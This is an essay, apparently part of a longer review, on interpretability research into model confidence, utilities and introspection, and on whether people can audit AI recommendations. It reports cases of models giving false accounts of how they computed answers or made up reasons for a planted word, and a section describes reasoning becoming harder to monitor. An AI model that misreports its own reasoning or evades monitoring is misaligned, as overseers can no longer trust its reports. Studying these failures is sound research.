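A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from activations. Suppose a model reads 1,000 patient records and the researchers know each patient's true risk. They look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

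$$\hat{r} = w\cdot h + b$$

as close as possible to that risk, where $h$ is the list of activations at one place in the network. If the formula also works on new patients, the activations contain information about risk.

A network may never use the information that a probe reads from its activations. For example, a network that decides whether to treat a patient might have only two activations. The first equals the patient's risk, and the second is 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise. The network treats the patient whenever the second is 1. A probe can read the risk perfectly from the first activation. Since patients with a fever tend to be at higher risk, that reading will help predict who gets treatment, although the network's decision doesn't depend on the first activation.

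An intervention can reveal this. Raising the first activation from 0.1 to 0.9 changes nothing, while switching the second from 0 to 1 makes the network treat. In real networks, researchers often use steering, which adds a direction $v$ to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{high}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{low}}$ are the average activations in two contrasting sets of cases, such as high and low confidence, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers can also copy activations from one case into another (patching), or replace them with an average to remove whatever was specific to the case.

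Interventions on a network's internal activity can also mislead. A strong intervention may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, and the direction in which researchers shift the activity may represent something other than what they had in mind.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

Much of this work concerns confidence, the stated probability that the model's own answer is right. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model computes its confidence when someone requests it or earlier. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and, later, a request for a confidence rating. The model processes the prompt in order, so its activity at the line break can't depend on the request.

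Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last position before the rating also changed the rating, but in later layers (30 to 35). This is consistent with the model forming an evaluation right after the answer and retrieving it when it gives the rating.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the activations for the answer with averages, and the confidence rating fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence, while restoring the one at the next position brought back almost none.

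The researchers also moved the line-break activation from a question with a low confidence rating into one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activation must carry information about confidence, not just the content of the answer.

A probe could also read confidence at the position just after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect. The probe results alone would have suggested that this position is one of the places where the model gets its rating.

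The stated confidence and the answer seem to have different immediate sources. Intervening at the position that produces the first word of the answer did not change the confidence rating. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while several measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words together explained only 10%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question separately from generating the answer.

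The ratings, though a separate evaluation, were worse than the average probability of the answer's words at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.71 against 0.75, where 0.5 is chance). The pathway also explains only part of how the model produces its ratings. With a short prompt, cutting the link from the line break to the rating changed about 21% of ratings, against about 10% for a control link. With a longer prompt, cutting it had no measurable effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the words in between.

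### Why the number can miss what the model knows

Smaller models often state confidence levels that have little relation to whether they are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were correct. The spread of their output probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did.

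Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used one probe on the internal activity of Qwen2.5 7B to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The directions the probes used were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Two random directions in a space that large would typically be about as close to perpendicular.

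This suggests that the model doesn't derive its stated confidence directly from its chance of being right. But perpendicular directions don't rule out a connection. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first would agree perfectly with a probe that uses only the second, even though their directions are perpendicular.

The relation between confidence and correctness in the model's internal activity also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar used contrasting sets of cases to find one direction that went with high confidence and another that went with being right. The cosine between them was +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence together, so in the second case the two directions pointed largely away from each other.

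*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components that respond very little to whether the answer is correct and may raise the stated confidence by default. Changing only the ten most important components improved calibration a good deal, while stronger interventions seemed to disrupt useful parts of the calculation. Better calibration alone doesn't make stated confidence more useful for telling good answers from poor ones.

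### Whether the decision uses the same confidence

Internal confidence helps explain a model's decisions only if it affects what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. They used confidence measured in the first round to predict when the models would abstain in the second.

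The probability GPT-4o had given its chosen answer, after calibration, predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. Raising this probability by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when the probability was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

When the researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards low confidence, it abstained on 66.5% of questions. Steering it towards high confidence cut this to 7.0%. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

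The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks because the direction may represent the inclination to abstain rather than confidence in an answer. The researchers found the direction by contrasting cases by their margin, which is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of choosing "abstain". Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when this margin was negative. The two-thirds figure has the same problem, because the shift in confidence is the change in the margin.

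The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when steered towards low confidence and 53.7% when steered towards high confidence. If it answered all the same questions under high-confidence steering plus some extra ones, it got about 51% of the extra ones right. Low-confidence steering thus made it skip many questions that it would have answered nearly as accurately as the ones it still answered.

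The first-round predictions don't have this flaw, and they also held for stated confidence. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the output probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at identifying correct answers. Stated confidence therefore reflects something about the coming decision besides the chance of being right. Kumaran found much the same in his separate study of commitment.

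It is still unknown whether one internal estimate produces both the number and the decision. The two Gemma studies steered with different directions, taken from different prompts and positions, and one measured the effect on ratings while the other measured the effect on abstention. A stronger test would steer with a single direction, built without reference to abstaining, and measure both outcomes. If the rating dropped from 0.9 to 0.4 and the model began to abstain at the same steering strength, a shared estimate would be the natural explanation.

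### Reasoning models

When a model reasons at length, it is harder to say what its stated confidence should match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compares how decisive the wording is with three internal estimates: the probabilities of the words, a reading from activations, and how often repeated attempts agree. The three estimates diverged on the same reasoning text. For example, a model might reach the same answer in all ten attempts while a probe on its activations reads 0.6. A stated confidence of 0.95 would then be faithful to the agreement between attempts but not to the probe reading.

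Reasoning did not automatically bring the wording closer to the internal estimates, and prompts that help other models express their confidence faithfully did not work here.

The stored evaluation still seems to be present after long reasoning. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues repeated their experiments with Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and patching and swapping activations again indicated that the evaluation is stored at the line break after the answer. But replacing that one activation with an average had little effect, because the reasoning text held copies of the same information.

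One response is to choose an internal estimate and train the model to report it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) calibrates a probe on a reasoning model's activations and then trains the model to state the probe's estimate, so the probe isn't needed afterwards. This ties the stated number to the model's activations, but the model's decisions may depend on something else.

The decision may also come before the written reasons. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which probes decoded a model's answer before it had finished reasoning. If a model has settled on treatment by its second sentence, a probability it states in its tenth may only be there to fit that decision. But the probe could also have detected a first guess that later reasoning might have overturned. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses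 probes to detect a model's decision to use a tool, and steering to see how changing that decision affects the reasoning that follows.

### Utilities inside the network

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices between outcomes, then trained probes to predict each outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations as it read a description of the outcome. The probes did poorly in small models, but in the largest ones they predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that large models represent values internally and don't just happen to choose consistently.

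The probes show that the model's activations contain information about the value of outcomes. A model trained on a lot of text about what people want will represent how good or bad an outcome is for most people, just as it represents whether a sentence is about money. A probe trained on the model's choices could detect this representation even if the model didn't use it to choose, in the same way that risk could be read perfectly from the two-activation network.

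Researchers would have to shift such a representation to show that it causes choices. They could ask the model to choose between a kayak and a bicycle, push the activations for the kayak in the direction of higher utility, and see whether the model switches to the kayak more often than after an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. A larger gap between the two utilities should require a larger push. If the model's stated score for the kayak also rose, the score and the choice would probably have a common source.

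Even then, the same value might have no influence on effort, as Zhou and Ackerman's contest entries suggest.

### A false account of mental arithmetic

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59, and what the model reports doing. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network and used it to trace which internal features contributed to the answer.

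The model computed the sum along two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the final digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" led to the conclusion that the sum ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace contained no carrying step. According to the researchers, the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, but it had to find its own way to get the right number without writing out the steps.

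The account is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, but it misdescribes how the model got its answer. This would matter if the model made a mistake. If it had answered 85, a developer relying on the account would conclude that it failed to carry the 1 and would train it on carrying. A developer using the trace would instead conclude that the final digit was right and the rough estimate was ten too low.

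The trace is limited because it relies on a substitute that only approximates the network, and the researchers found such traces satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Adding two numbers is also not a decision under uncertainty. The case shows that a fluent, checkable account can be false, but not how often this happens when a model explains a choice.

Later work suggests how a model could perform a task without being able to report its method. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) studies which internal representations a model can report, using the Jacobian lens, a tool that picks out concepts the model is ready to put into words. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the research, describes an intervention on a model's representation of the fact that a text is in Spanish. The model could no longer use this fact properly in reports or flexible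 reasoning, but it still processed the language automatically as before. If models also do arithmetic automatically, a model asked about its method would have little information to report and would give a textbook answer instead.

### Evidence for limited introspection

Models can report some facts about their own internal activity that can't be inferred from the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested this by recording the activation pattern for a concept, adding it to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought.

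At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one in trials without an injection. In some successful trials, the model reported an injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own words.

Lindsey also tested the model's reports of its intentions by putting an out-of-place word into its reply and asking whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also planted the matching concept in its earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier activity, but the reasons it made up were false.

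These experiments meet one of Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's requirements for introspection, because an outsider could not learn about the planted concept from the prompt. But a success rate of one in five under the best conditions is far too low to rely on, and Lindsey calls the ability unreliable and dependent on context. Noticing a planted concept is also easier than reporting how strongly a prediction of 0.3 and a concern about missed cases each contributed to a recommendation.

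The arithmetic case and the planted concepts are consistent, because a model can have access to some of its internal activity but not the rest. Its answers about that activity sound the same whether or not it has access to it.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

By late 2026, models were writing out less of their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the institute's tests found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For the best earlier model, the figure was about 6 minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across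 the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without written steps improves as they get better at predicting text.

A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning can also compare a probability with a threshold that way. Its written numbers may still be accurate, but it needs them less, so editing the text is less likely to change its decision.

Tools that turn activations into words could fill part of the gap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one. An autoencoder learns to compress data into a form from which it can rebuild the original, and here the compressed form is ordinary text. If the activations can be rebuilt from the text, then the text carries their information, but its words may not mean what a reader would take them to mean.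 For example, the phrase "a worried parent" could become a code for high risk.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved Jacobian lens that more reliably reveals the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the original lens finds something significant, but warns that after-the-fact analysis is easy to overinterpret. If such a tool showed "risk about 0.3" just before a model recommended treatment, researchers would still have to change that value and check whether the recommendation changed.

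Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that they are becoming more necessary as models write down less of their thinking, but his team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

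## What people can check when they see the predictions and utilities

Most users can't inspect a model's activations or edit its reasoning. They see a recommendation and perhaps the numbers printed with it. Liu and colleagues call DeLLMa "human-auditable" because it shows its forecasts and utilities. Whether users catch mistakes this way depends on what they can check from the numbers and how they respond to seeing them.

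### Four checks

Suppose a medical assistant states a 0.3 probability of disease, assigns a harm of 1 to a false alarm and 4 to a missed case, and recommends treatment. A reader can check these numbers in four ways. Each check has some value even if the numbers played no part in the decision.

| Check | What it shows in any case | What it shows only if the numbers produced the decision |
|---|---|---|
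| Compare forecasts with outcomes | How good the forecasts are | Whether bad forecasts caused bad decisions |
| Compare the utilities with one's own priorities | Whether the reader shares the stated priorities | Whether those priorities shaped the recommendation |
| Recompute the choice | Whether the action follows from the numbers | Whether the model chose the action for that reason |
| Find the number on which the choice turns | How wrong the forecast could be before the reader should choose differently | Whether the model would choose differently too |

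Comparing forecasts with outcomes takes many cases. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, anywhere from 21 to 39 of them could easily be ill. Good calibration also isn't enough to identify which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that confidence measures typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. In its example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers.

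Readers can catch some bad forecasts without waiting for outcomes, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence for each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Depending on the method, the totals averaged from 198% to 315% when the model had proposed the answer, and from 135% to 243% when the user had.

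Readers who disagree with the stated utilities can substitute their own. A hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should treat at probabilities above 0.1 rather than 0.2. If the model's probabilities are good, the hospital can apply that threshold to them whatever the model's reasons were.

Recomputing the choice from the stated predictions and utilities is most informative when the result differs from the actual choice. If the assistant had advised against treatment, for example, its stated numbers could not explain the advice. But when a program computes the decision from those numbers, the results always match, even if the forecast is badly wrong.

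Readers can use the turning point to see which disagreements matter. Here the recommendation changes if the probability falls below 0.2, or if a missed case is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A reader who is confident that neither is true can accept the recommendation without settling on exact numbers.

### Why a visible mistake may not be the cause

Correcting a model's forecasts won't change its decisions if it doesn't use the forecasts to decide. This is true even when the forecasts look like the cause of bad decisions, as when a model states low probabilities of illness and withholds treatment, and many of the patients turn out to be ill. When Sun and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate probabilities, the probabilities improved much more than the decisions it made in separate conversations.

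Careful reading doesn't seem to solve this problem. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from two models' reasoning on simple maths problems and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. They then asked 80 university graduates which of four sentences had changed the later one when removed. The graduates were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

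The test is harsh because it counted a sentence as influential if removing it changed what the model wrote next, even if the final answer would have been the same. In one example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which few readers would consider a reason for what followed. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a reader's sense of which step led to which.

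### Confidence scores and people's judgement

People are also poor at judging whether an answer is right. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers and explanations from three older models and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. With ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the difference.

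The wording of the explanations could convey some of the missing information. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses to explanations whose wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. Confidence scores might be more useful when there are only two options, such as treating or not treating, because anyone who spots a wrong answer then knows the right one.

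A later experiment with yes-or-no medical questions found no such benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no scores, and the others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or a score for each word. Accuracy was 66% without scores and 62% to 65% with them, and the differences were not significant.

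People who saw scored arguments searched the web less and followed the accompanying links for 32% of answers, compared with 56% in the group without scores. Word-level scores raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select the answers for the quality of their scores, so better scores might have helped more. But the experiment suggests that people can rely on a detailed breakdown instead of checking outside sources, without becoming more accurate.

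### Seeing the steps and working through them

Breaking a problem into steps had mixed effects in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 233 people checked ten factual claims with an AI adviser that was right on seven of them. Showing the adviser's steps and intermediate answers lowered people's accuracy from 71% to 67%. On the three claims where the advice was wrong, average accuracy fell from 34% to 24%.

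Another group worked through the steps themselves before making a final decision. They agreed with the adviser less often, and the researchers conclude that this approach can help when advice is misleading. But this group did better than the group without steps on two of the misleading claims and much worse on the third, so its average was also 34%.

Clear steps help more when the mistake is visible in them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students looked for planted errors in solutions to school maths problems. Students who used an interactive diagram with colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem found the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who read plain text.

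The students' accuracy at judging whether a solution was right also rose, from 73.5% to 85.6%, but nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90%. The results on locating errors are better evidence. They show that people can find a wrong calculation on the page, which is useful whether or not the model relied on that calculation.

Experts who see an agent's actual plan can find faults that are not necessarily visible in the action it chose. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) describes AI researchers and developers who found such bugs by inspecting the planning trees of a game-playing agent that was not a language model. The trees were large, and the paper suggests that reviewers may need a structured procedure to find the flaws in them.

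### Arguments on both sides and evidence without a verdict

The content of an explanation can matter as much as its level of detail. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 people to judge answers to hard science and maths problems that they mostly couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
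|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of seven judgements and could easily be chance.

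People rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written those arguments after the AI answered, so although they were plausible, they could not be a record of how the AI had reached its answer.

Another approach is to show people the evidence without the verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker correctly judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. The researchers measured its confidence by how often 50 repeated answers agreed. People first rated all the sentences without help, and the researchers then replaced the AI's verdict with the human majority's on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. On those, the human majority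 was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could see the AI's search results and selected quotations.

Showing people the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led them to rely on it too much. The benefit of showing only the evidence disappeared as the raters gained practice, and by then displays that pointed people towards an answer did harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar limit on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

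### The missing test of forecasts and utilities

The experiment closest to showing people predictions and utilities used older software rather than a language model. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study in which 121 people decided on 12 loan applications with advice that was right for eight of them. Some participants also saw the predicted financial result of lending and of not lending.

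People who saw the predictions with the advice followed wrong advice 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% for people who saw only the advice. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). It came mostly from predicted losses, which made people more willing to follow advice against lending. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 65.5% with the predictions and 65.9% without them.

Because the predictions determined the advice, they were faithful reasons for it. They therefore always supported the advice, even when it was wrong, and checking the arithmetic could never reveal a mistake. The display combined the chance of default and the money at stake into one figure, so people could not compare either one with their own judgement.

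No published study appears to have tested whether users can find errors in a language-model system that shows forecasts and utilities separately. DeLLMa's human study compared rankings of outcomes and did not test whether people could find errors.

Researchers could fill this gap with an experiment in which people review treatment recommendations based on a cost ratio set by a hospital. Some recommendations would contain a planted error in the probability, the costs or the final step. One group would see only the recommendation, a second would also see the numbers, and a third would see the numbers and the evidence behind the forecast. The researchers would measure how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations, whether they found the error, and whether they could predict what the system would do if a number changed.

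Half of each group should review a system that computes its decisions from the numbers, and the other half a model whose decisions stayed the same in tests that edited the numbers. If people blame a wrong forecast for a wrong decision equally often in both halves, they can't tell a real cause from a number printed beside the decision. To reliably detect a fall in the acceptance of wrong advice from 54% to 47%, the experiment would need about 800 judgements of wrong advice per group, about eight times as many as Palod and colleagues had.

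### A checking procedure

Someone deploying such a system can work through the following steps, starting on past cases before anyone relies on the advice.

| Step | Test | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what makes the final choice | Trace whether code or the model turns the numbers into an action | If the model chooses, the numbers are only possible reasons until an editing test supports them |
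| Score the forecasts | Compare several hundred of them with outcomes, for both calibration and ranking | With good ranking but poor calibration, adjust the threshold; with poor ranking, don't use the forecasts for individual cases |
| Check that the numbers fit together | Add up the probabilities of exclusive outcomes, and ask for the same trade-off in two ways | Calculations that combine the numbers may give the wrong answer |
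| Compare the costs | Have the people responsible for the decision set their own cost ratio first | The advice may serve someone else's priorities, so replace the model's costs |
| Recompute each choice | Apply the agreed costs to the stated probability, and note the turning point | The model misapplied the costs or used another belief, so the numbers don't explain the action |
| Look for missing information | Run the sufficiency test, and compare the model's losses with those of a fixed threshold | The model's actions use information the probabilities leave out, so a fixed threshold may do worse |
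| Edit the probability | Move it across the threshold without changing the rest of the record | If the action stays the same, don't use the number to diagnose errors |
| Test the display on its users | Plant errors and count how often people accept right and wrong advice | If the numbers make people accept more wrong advice, show the evidence before the verdict |

If code makes the final choice, the developer should change details that ought not to matter, such as the patient's name, and check whether the forecast changes. There is no need to edit the probability. The developer should repeat the tests after any change of model or prompt, since either can alter the results. The developer should also repeat the test with users as they gain experience, because the display in Jain and colleagues' study helped raters at first but later stopped helping.
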